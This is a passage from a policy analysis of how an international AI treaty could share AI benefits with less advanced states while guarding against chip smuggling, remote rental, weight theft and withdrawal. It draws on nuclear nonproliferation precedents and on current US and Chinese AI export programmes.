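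Governments may also hesitate to ask for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed its parties to demand inspections at short notice since 1997, and none did so in the first 25 years. An accusation is a serious diplomatic step, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

### Resale

Researchers know most about resale, because prosecutors and journalists have spent years tracking how American chips reach China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's AI computing power.

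The range is wide because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. Epoch AI based one estimate on public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled the result up to a middle figure of 530,000, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The true share could be from 10% to 80%. A second estimate, the number of sellers in China's grey market multiplied by the amount each might sell, came to 700,000. The two figures are reassuringly close, although they rely partly on the same news reports.

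Other evidence suggests that the trade is large, but its exact size is unclear. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts this at 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. Either number would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range after adjusting for differences in chip speed, but SemiAnalysis has not published the chip count behind its claim, and its figure may include chips smuggled in 2026.

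Criminal cases give firmer but smaller numbers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over a scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against treating that whole sum as smuggled, since the prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers were diverted to China. They also allege that the defendants deceived the people inspecting the equipment. The charges are unproven.

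Chip counts can be disputed even when they are honest. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had counted every chip, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An AI agreement would rely on the same kind of count, so it would need inspectors who do not work for the company that sold the chips.

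These figures come from one country's attempt to keep chips out of China, where demand is strong and selling them is legal. If China joined an agreement, its police and customs officers would have a reason to stop the trade, and the remaining buyers would be much smaller. But an agreement with strict limits could tolerate far less leakage. If enforcement had stopped 99% of the chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate, 6,600 would still have got through, enough to reach the MIRI draft's upper limit in less than five days.

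### Remote rental and the American measures of November 2026

A non-party can also rent time on chips located abroad. American rules generally let Chinese companies do this in third countries until a new Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November 2026, took effect three days later.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country on an American list of arms-embargoed destinations. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

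The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre must get permission if it later starts renting that much computing power to a restricted company. Those already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect to continue. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the check on customers also covers those that train models on behalf of restricted companies. If a data centre refuses to describe its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

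The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments every month. If a country tolerates evasion, the US government may impose import restrictions or blacklist companies.

An AI agreement could borrow much of this by replacing the list of embargoed countries with a list of non-parties, but it would need a lower threshold. A restricted company can rent 700 H100s without triggering the rule, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 41 days. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s.

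The rule may not survive a legal challenge. For years the Commerce Department told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The department had also asked Congress for the authority to regulate remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out both problems and notes the department's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, a sign of disagreement within the government.

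Congress may soon supply firmer ground. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, as reported by Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
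- The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.
- The **Match Act** would press allies to restrict the sale of chip-making equipment to China, and would extend American controls abroad if negotiations failed.

As of early December, none of them was law, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century. The Senate has separately passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling with 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rewards could help uncover the large share of smuggling that investigators miss.

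Nvidia has begun tracking its chips before the law requires it. On 30 November it said that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps customers prove where their chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the software probably covers around 1% of the world's computing power. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites but has disclosed no penalties for refusing to take part.

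TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A customer in another country could rent a tracked chip in an approved building in Malaysia and use it to train a prohibited model. Location checks can help against resale, but stopping this kind of remote use depends on the company renting out the chips knowing its customers and telling the truth about them.

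### Theft from a poorly protected site

A well-meaning recipient can still lose the technology to theft. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, so the supplier has to judge the site's security before delivery.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines make adequate physical protection a condition of sale, and an international convention sets basic duties for guarding nuclear material. No equivalent exists for model weights. The American rule of November 2026 formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had included an export control on model weights and a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the immediate loss is small, but an agreement would need something like both measures.

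Scher and colleagues propose converting existing large data centres into monitored facilities with tamper-evident equipment and guards against unauthorised access. If a building could not meet the standard, its chips would have to move to one that could. This would be awkward for a low-income state, because the chips from its new data centre might end up in a neighbouring country. To avoid this, the supplier could pay for the required security as part of the side benefit.

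Limiting how fast data can leave a site would partly protect a model's weights from being copied. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the site runs 1,000 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. At about four bytes a token, the site needs to send out 200 kilobytes of text a second. If the outgoing connection allowed no more than that, a thief using all of it would need 58 days to copy the weights. A site running 20,000 copies would need a connection 20 times as fast, so the weights could be copied in about three days. The limit therefore protects small sites better than large ones, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

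### Trained people who leave

Under secrecy laws, the authorities can punish an engineer who takes documents to another country, but only if they can reach the engineer. A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands for Pakistan in 1975 with knowledge of European centrifuges, and Pakistan was already enriching uranium when a Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983. An appeal court later overturned the verdict because he had not been properly served with the summons.

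Legal duties work better on people who want to keep their ties to the country that imposes them. In October 2022 the United States restricted its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and many who worked for Chinese chip companies soon stopped. An engineer who trained under an AI agreement and then went home would often have no comparable tie to the supplier country. Most governments would also resist a ban on emigration, and engineers would still know the training methods they had learned, whatever the law required.

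Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If so, inspectors could feasibly interview many of them and notice if a group went missing. The draft would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum, and it cites a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. In the same decade, several governments funded civilian research by such scientists who stayed in Russia. Good jobs may keep more people from taking their skills elsewhere than legal duties do, although a rival employer can always offer more.

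### North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty

Withdrawal differs from the other routes because a state can do it openly, and often lawfully. Article X of the NPT lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain these events to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance. No one has to agree with the explanation, and Article X does not require the state to return anything. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement lasts only while the state is a party to the NPT, so the inspectors lose their rights when it leaves.

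North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1985. In February 1993 the IAEA, relying partly on American satellite images, asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal the next month. Stricter inspection had uncovered a problem, but it also prompted North Korea to try to leave. North Korea suspended its notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

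Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium-producing reactor and its reprocessing plant, and Washington promised it fuel oil and, later, two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice period in 1993.

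North Korea kept the reactor, which it had built itself, and the reprocessing plant. It also kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which had been under IAEA supervision for eight years and contained enough plutonium for several bombs. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

Under the 1994 deal, suppliers would deliver the main nuclear components for North Korea's two power reactors only after the IAEA was satisfied with the country's account of its earlier plutonium production. When the project ended, the suppliers had spent more than a billion dollars, mostly on construction, but had not handed over a working reactor. North Korea refused to let them take home their construction vehicles and machinery. Delivery in stages had protected the suppliers from the worst outcome. The danger came from the fuel rods that the deal had left in the country under seal.

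Transferred AI chips would be more like those fuel rods than the unbuilt reactors. A state could misuse them in much less time than the almost four years North Korea took between expelling the inspectors and testing a nuclear weapon.

Other governments did little with the time they had. The IAEA referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003, but China opposed sanctions and the Council took no action. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the country's nuclear programme after the 2006 test.

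### A duty to give the hardware up

Some nuclear suppliers have tried to fill the gap that Article X leaves. Under American law, nuclear cooperation agreements with states that lack nuclear weapons must let the United States demand the return of equipment and material if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends inspections. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged other exporters to ask for similar rights. No supplier seems to have used such a right to recover a reactor from an unwilling state. A reactor that has run for years is radioactive and practically impossible to move. Chips are much easier to ship back, but they are also easier to hide.

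Under the MIRI draft, the agreement itself would require a departing state to give up the hardware. The state would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping the other parties ensure that it could not build a dangerous system afterward. It would have to send every group of chips above the 16-H100 threshold, and any advanced chip-making equipment, under their supervision to a place approved by the governing council, or make them permanently unusable. This would apply to all such hardware on its territory, including hardware it paid for itself.

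Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year, but neither makes a departing state give up its equipment. A government that ran its hospital and tax systems on its data centre would find the terms hard to accept, and one that foresaw this might never join.

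If the duty worked, the supplier could meet the participation condition with a smaller benefit. In the earlier example, a data centre raised a capable state's chance of building a dangerous system from 0.10 to 0.20, which raised the benefit needed to keep it in the agreement from 7 to 17. If the state were certain to lose the data centre on leaving, the benefit needed would return to 7. If it had an even chance of keeping the data centre, its expected chance of success would be 0.15 and the benefit needed would be 12. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance that other governments would enforce the duty therefore lowers the benefit needed by one unit.

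The 12 months' notice helps only if the state respects it. A state that expels inspectors on the first day could use 1,000 chips to reach the draft's upper limit in 29 days, with 11 months of notice left. The expulsion would be the real warning, and other governments would need to have agreed beforehand how to respond to it.

MIRI's earlier treaty draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips. Chip sales to parties would have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales would not. *If Anyone Builds It* justifies this on the grounds that factories last longer than chips, and says it would be especially serious if a country joined, built a chip industry and then withdrew. The rule seems sensible, but it would deny many governments the benefit they want most for their long-term independence.

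Suppliers keep some influence over equipment after they deliver it, because complex machines need parts and maintenance. The final version of the Match Act would use this influence against China by requiring companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines there. An earlier version would have banned the servicing outright. Permits that Washington can refuse later may give it more leverage than an immediate ban, because factory owners would still have servicing to lose.

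### Locks, instalments and leases

Chips could also be built to stop working unless someone renews their permission. Scher and colleagues suggest hardware locks that need approval from several parties, so that if a state left the agreement, the others could disable its chips by withholding approval. Requiring several approvals would also make it harder for one government to shut down a recipient's chips over an unrelated quarrel. The United States and China could instead install switches in each other's data centres to permanently disable the chips there.

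The longer each permission lasts, the more computing a state could do before its chips stopped. With 1,000 chips, a state that had just renewed a 90-day permission could do three times as much computing as the draft's upper limit. With a weekly permission, it could do about a quarter of the limit. For 100,000 chips, even a one-day permission would be too long. Permission for a fixed number of operations would avoid this problem, because a larger data centre would use it up sooner.

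No supplier can confidently offer such chips today. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's tracking software can report a chip's location but cannot switch the chip off, because the company wanted to calm fears of hidden controls. A state that holds the hardware also has years to look for a way around the lock. Negotiators should probably treat a lock as a way to delay misuse until other governments can act.

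Delivering chips in instalments limits how many a state can keep if it leaves the agreement, and needs no new technology. If the supplier sends 250 chips a year instead of 1,000 at once, a state that leaves after the first delivery needs 116 days to perform 10²⁴ operations instead of 29. This protection weakens as the state accumulates chips, and weakens faster as training methods improve. The supplier could slow this by taking back old chips with each new delivery to cap the state's computing power. Each exchange would also confirm that the state still had the old chips.

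A lease would make returning the chips a normal part of the contract, but the owner might still be unable to recover them. After Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, foreign leasing companies demanded the return of more than 400 aircraft. Russia let its airlines register the planes at home and keep flying them. The airlines struggled to get parts, and the owners spent years seeking compensation from insurers and the airlines. A state could seize a leased data centre in the same way without leaving the agreement.

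The surest physical safeguard is to keep the data centre outside the recipient state. Scher and colleagues mention placing key infrastructure in third countries, where other parties could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. A less advanced state would then use computing power hosted in a neutral country, which would make it less dependent on any single supplier.

### Enforcement against an unwilling state

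States have surrendered dangerous equipment before, but usually by agreement or after losing a war. Libya let American and British officials remove its centrifuges in 2004 as part of a deal to end its isolation. Iraq gave up its highly enriched reactor fuel after its defeat in 1991. An AI agreement could encourage voluntary surrender by paying a departing state for its chips, which might cost less than any punishment.

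If the state refused, governments would normally begin, under the MIRI draft, with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Sanctioning a low-income state would do little economic harm to the other parties but could hurt its population badly. The United Arab Emirates would be harder to sanction because it is a major oil exporter and hosts American forces, and Washington might well decide that a few thousand chips were not worth the damage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

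As a last resort, the draft would allow sabotage through computer networks, seizure of chips and military attack. Any party could take these steps if it had credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence. The acting party would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. Parties would not have to wait for a vote that an ally of the target could block. But a powerful state could decide for itself that the evidence was good enough, because the governing council, initially the United States and China, would review the action only after it began. A state that had left the agreement would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate.

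The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme give some idea of the harm that sabotage and military strikes can cause. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges by 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium, and the worm spread to many thousands of computers outside the programme. The Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 did far more damage, but they were part of a 12-day war that killed about a thousand people in Iran. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

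A data centre would be an easier target than a uranium plant under a mountain. It depends on power lines and cooling, and destroying it would release no radiation. But it may also serve the country's hospitals and banks, and an attack could not destroy model weights that the government had already copied elsewhere. A threat to attack would be most believable against a huge site that was clearly training a dangerous system. A government with 1,000 ageing chips could reasonably expect that nobody would go to war over them. For small transfers, the supplier's main protection is therefore the limit it sets on how much the state holds at any time.

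## Will states accept controlled access when rival suppliers offer more?

Hosted access and finished applications are the safest benefits to offer because the supplier can withdraw them. That also makes them the least valuable to a government that wants its own AI capability. A low-income state with no such plans may accept them gladly. India or the United Arab Emirates may ask why it should give up a national programme for a service that foreigners can switch off, especially if another supplier will sell it hardware or publish model weights.

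### The price of dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that sharing AI's benefits can amount to dependency. They want poorer countries to get access through arrangements "not overreliant on the control of the US or China". They compare benefit sharing to foreign aid, which rival powers have long used to win influence, but expect benefit sharing to affect world politics more because few countries can supply advanced AI.

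Rich countries have the same worry. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, a policy brief from an American think tank, describes a fear that Washington might use a "kill switch to force any diplomatic agreement". Some governments have responded by favouring domestic companies in public contracts or requiring data to stay in the country. In early 2026, the Atlantic Council thought a wider turn away from American infrastructure was still mostly a risk rather than something already happening.

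Companies have already cut off ordinary software for political reasons. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner, though India had not. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

Fear of a cut-off can lead a state to choose a weaker service, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state values one supplier's hosted service at 10 a year. Each year the service has a 10% chance of being cut off, which would cause a loss of 30 because the state's hospitals and tax offices rely on it. On average the service is worth 10 − 3 = 7 a year. A weaker service valued at 8, with a 2% chance of the same loss, is worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4 on average, so the state prefers it.

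If the state keeps a downloaded model ready as a fallback, it might lose only 10 from a cut-off. The better service is then worth 9 and the weaker one 7.8, so the state chooses the better one. Open-weight models may therefore make controlled access easier to accept, although they also weaken the supplier's threat to withdraw it.

American officials present controlled access as a good deal for both sides. When the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge data centre campus in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as "extending the world's leading American tech stack to an important strategic partner" (IBTimes UK's *Khanna Criticises Trump-Backed AI Project to Open Data Center in Dubai*). David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said such deals would make American technology the global standard before competitors caught up (Gunia, 2025, *Will ‘massive’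 Gulf deals cement the US lead in the race*). The recipient gets better systems than it could build itself, years sooner. These are reasons to buy the service, but they do not address a government's worry that it could lose access.

### Fuel banks and the right to enrich

Nuclear suppliers have faced this problem for decades. A country with power reactors can buy enriched uranium abroad or make its own, and suppliers would rather sell it fuel than an enrichment plant that could also be used for a bomb programme. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. States that renounced these technologies would have reliable access to fuel at a reasonable price.

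Many developing countries objected that Article IV of the NPT calls peaceful nuclear technology an "inalienable right", and that they had already accepted one division between nuclear haves and have-nots when they gave up weapons. Some also doubted that suppliers would keep politics out of fuel deliveries, and Iran's experience supported that doubt. In the 1970s Iran lent France a billion dollars and acquired an indirect share in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France. After the 1979 revolution the two countries disputed the money for years, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich at home, though it does not explain why they did so in secret.

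The proposals may even have encouraged some states to consider enrichment. Argentina announced in 2006 that it would revive an idle plant, and Canada, Australia and South Africa wanted to keep the option open. Spaniel describes the same motive in states that expect to lose the ability to build a bomb. Uranium prices were also rising fast, so the proposals were probably not the only cause.

Fuel guarantees went ahead in a weaker form. Russia set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, and the United States created its own reserve. The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and filled it two years later with 90 tonnes, about one full load for a typical large reactor. An IAEA member can buy from the bank at the market price if its normal supply fails for political reasons and its inspections are in good order. The member does not have to renounce enrichment, because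 too many governments would have opposed a bank that required this.

No state is known to have bought fuel from the IAEA's bank. The bank may still reassure buyers, but it guarantees only part of what they need. It stores uranium as a chemical compound, which one of a few companies must then make into fuel rods for the buyer's particular reactor. A reserve of computing power for AI would likewise guarantee only part of what states need if the supplier of the models could still withdraw them.

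The United Arab Emirates accepted the bargain that other states had refused. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, a pledge that American officials came to call the "gold standard". It had no enrichment plant to close and wanted reactors quickly. South Korea built four of them. In 2012 the Emirati nuclear company signed contracts with six suppliers in several countries for about 15 years' worth of fuel, so no single foreign government could easily have cut off the whole supply.

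The Emirati agreement also permits revision if another state in the region secures looser terms from the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Such a clause makes it easier for a state to be the first to accept strict conditions. But a concession to one state can then weaken the conditions on another, which is now a concern because of Saudi Arabia.

### Saudi Arabia holds out

Saudi Arabia and the United States negotiated over civil nuclear cooperation for more than a decade. The talks repeatedly stalled because the United States wanted the kingdom to give up enrichment and reprocessing and to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. The Trump administration dropped both demands from the agreement the two governments signed in July 2026, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) by the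 Arms Control Association, an American group that opposes the deal as written. The association counts 144 states that have ratified an additional protocol.

Under the US-Saudi nuclear agreement, the two governments could agree in writing to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would be limited to 5% at first and could rise to 20% after a further study. The IAEA would make short-notice inspections, but only at sites connected with the cooperation. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, and Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied to critics that Washington would not make an agreement that created a proliferation risk (Africanews' *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026)).

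Press reports describe a possible "black box" uranium enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia that Americans would build and run, with Saudi staff kept away from the centrifuges. This would resemble a foreign-operated AI data centre on the recipient's soil. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could leak through the joint study or the paperwork that the Saudi regulator requires. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant if relations broke down.

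Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia instead of the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. In *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, the American law firm Steptoe expects the kingdom to pursue cooperation with China or another less restrictive supplier if the agreement collapses. The Arms Control Association doubts that China or Russia would supply enrichment technology. Neither has done so, both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. Both views could be right, since Chinese and Russian companies are already bidding for the kingdom's first reactors and might sell those without an enrichment plant. Washington may therefore have relaxed its conditions on enrichment to compete with an offer that neither China nor Russia had made.

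The United States did ask for something in return. The agreement provides for a list of qualified suppliers, which the Arms Control Association believes is meant to favour American companies. The day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the text contains no such condition. The United States has thus shown more interest in commercial and diplomatic loyalty than in the inspections it used to demand.

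AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to enter into force in December 2026, although Democratic majorities in the next Congress could make it hard to carry out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* says the Emiratis may now seek a similar relaxation of their own terms. They kept a strict promise for 17 years and would otherwise have worse terms than Saudi Arabia, which refused to make one. A less advanced state offered a place in an AI agreement could reasonably decide to wait for better terms.

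### Why suppliers undercut one another

Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist, argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that cases like this are the normal result of competition between suppliers. When no cartel restrains the suppliers, buyers can play them off against one another and obtain nuclear technology on weaker terms. The great powers try to limit such transfers, and in her account they succeed most often when one power dominates the world and least often when there are several. She adds that intense security rivalry between them makes success less likely.

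Even allies can undercut each other's controls, as happened with Brazil. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts for reactor fuel and made some existing ones conditional, including Brazil's. The next year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States protested, but West Germany wanted the business. Most of the plants never went into operation, and Brazil's armed forces began a secret nuclear programme. They had enriched uranium by the late 1980s, though Brazil later gave up any interest in a bomb.

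Rivals can also cooperate to stop the spread of a technology they both have. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), explain the NPT as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each wanted to stop the other's friends from getting nuclear weapons, so each accepted a duty to hold back its own. A state refused by one superpower then had little hope of help from the other. In 1977, for example, a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, which joined other Western governments in pressing South Africa to stop, and the test did not take place.

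In the earlier example, the state with a fallback valued the better AI service at 9 and the weaker one at 7.8. If only the better supplier required safety inspections, and these reduced the value of its service to the state by 2, its offer would be worth 7 and the state would choose the weaker service. If both suppliers required them, the values would fall to 7 and 5.8, and the state would still choose the better service. A safety condition therefore puts a supplier at much less of a disadvantage when its rival imposes the same one.

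For AI, this makes relations between Washington and Beijing more important than the details of any single offer. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA (2026). The two countries could one day use shared tests to set common conditions of sale. But neither the warnings nor the testing methods cover what they supply to other states, and their present programmes work against this.

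### What the United States and China offer

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, his science adviser Michael Kratsios added three elements, according to the Atlantic Council brief. The first would include a partner country's leading AI companies in the packages, the second would provide finance through bodies including the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank, and the third would create a corps of technical volunteers to help governments use AI in public services. Buyers have to respect American export controls but do not have to limit their own AI development.

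Pax Silica is a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, said its first countries were chosen for reasons such as their semiconductor companies or mineral resources (Free Malaysia Today's *US moves to deepen minerals supply in AI race with China* (2025)). *Pax Silica signals US shift from chips to full AI stack* quotes him as saying that it "started by focusing on the suppliers". A low-income state with no minerals or factories would have little to offer it.

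On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine of its Pax Silica partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably follow. The signatories agree that they should protect sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge, from theft, illicit transfer and hostile buyers. They also mention misuse that could threaten their own security and propose a working group on AI "security and resilience". The declaration comes no closer than this to a safety condition, and it sets no limit on what a signatory may train or release.

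The United States may also demand exclusivity from its partners. In August, Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* described a draft State Department letter to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI cooperation. The draft says that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official confirmed that the target was China's new AI organisation. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether officials would change it first.

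The campus in Abu Dhabi offers much more computing power than either programme does in general terms. Its planned five gigawatts would run about 3.6 million H100 chips, by the rough figure used earlier for a chip and its cooling. If all of them worked together, they could match the training of Grok 4 in about four days. G42, an Emirati company with past ties to China, is to build the campus, and American companies are to operate the data centres. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Gunia, considers the risks more limited under American operation than if the chips went directly to Gulf companies. American officials defended the deal partly by arguing that refusing it might have led to an AI alliance between the Gulf and China.

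The conditions in Abu Dhabi concern who controls the chips and whether China can get access to them. These conditions would help an AI agreement, because an operator that knows its customers can stop a prohibited training run. But the United Arab Emirates has not had to accept limits on dangerous AI in exchange for the chips, and it would be hard to ask for such limits once the campus is running.

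China's main offer is its open-weight models, which states can use without Beijing's permission. In July 2026 it also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai with 28 other countries. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026) lists members from four continents, including Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. It also cites an academic study that found none of eight Western or like-minded AI governance bodies put development at the centre of its work.

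At the launch, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, according to WAM's *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance* (2026). China will also set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups and help 30 countries use its weather-warning system. If the training places were divided equally among the 134 members of the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each country would get only seven or eight a year.

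WAICO's founding agreement names beneficial, safe and fair AI as an aim (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Xi did not make the training or the weather system conditional on any limit on AI development, and he did not ask recipients to avoid American technology. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that in his speech he opposed "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", the usual Chinese complaint about American export controls.

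The supply of open models from China may not last. Reuters reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to some leading Chinese models. If it imposes them, a state would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but it might have to choose between an ageing copy and a paid service from a Chinese company. Relying on that service would make it dependent on China in much the way it now fears depending on the United States.

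| Offer | What recipients get | Safety limits on AI development? | Loyalty to the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Packages of chips, models and applications, with finance and advice | No | Encourages reliance on American technology |
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Shared investment and secure supply chains | No, but members agree to protect sensitive technology | Yes, if Washington sends the draft letter as written |
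| Abu Dhabi campus | Computing power on Emirati soil | No, but operators can control who uses the chips | Yes, through American operators and limits on Chinese access |
| WAICO and Chinese training | Courses, cooperation centres, weather warnings | No | None announced |
| Chinese open-weight models | A copy to run and modify | No | None while Beijing allows their release |

None of these offers requires the recipient to accept limits on dangerous AI in return for access. An agreement that did would have to compete with all of them.

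### Would Washington let its companies build abroad?

On 20 November, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which casts doubt on what the United States will offer in this competition. He then said, "If they do that, they can," but that he would put "a tremendous tax" on them, according to the Associated Press report *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, carried by WFTV. He added that he had not yet told his staff.

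Reports that Trump opposes U.S. firms building data centers overseas are accurate, but there is no ban. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes that only Congress can impose a tax. Trump seems to have particular projects in mind. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reports that he singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland and said his administration would not allow it.

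In February Kratsios was offering foreign governments American AI infrastructure, and in November the president threatened to tax American companies for building it. A government choosing between suppliers has to guess which policy will last. Even if the president never acts on the threat, it makes a cut-off seem more likely to the buyer, which in the earlier example was enough to make a weaker service look better.

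### What less advanced states ask for

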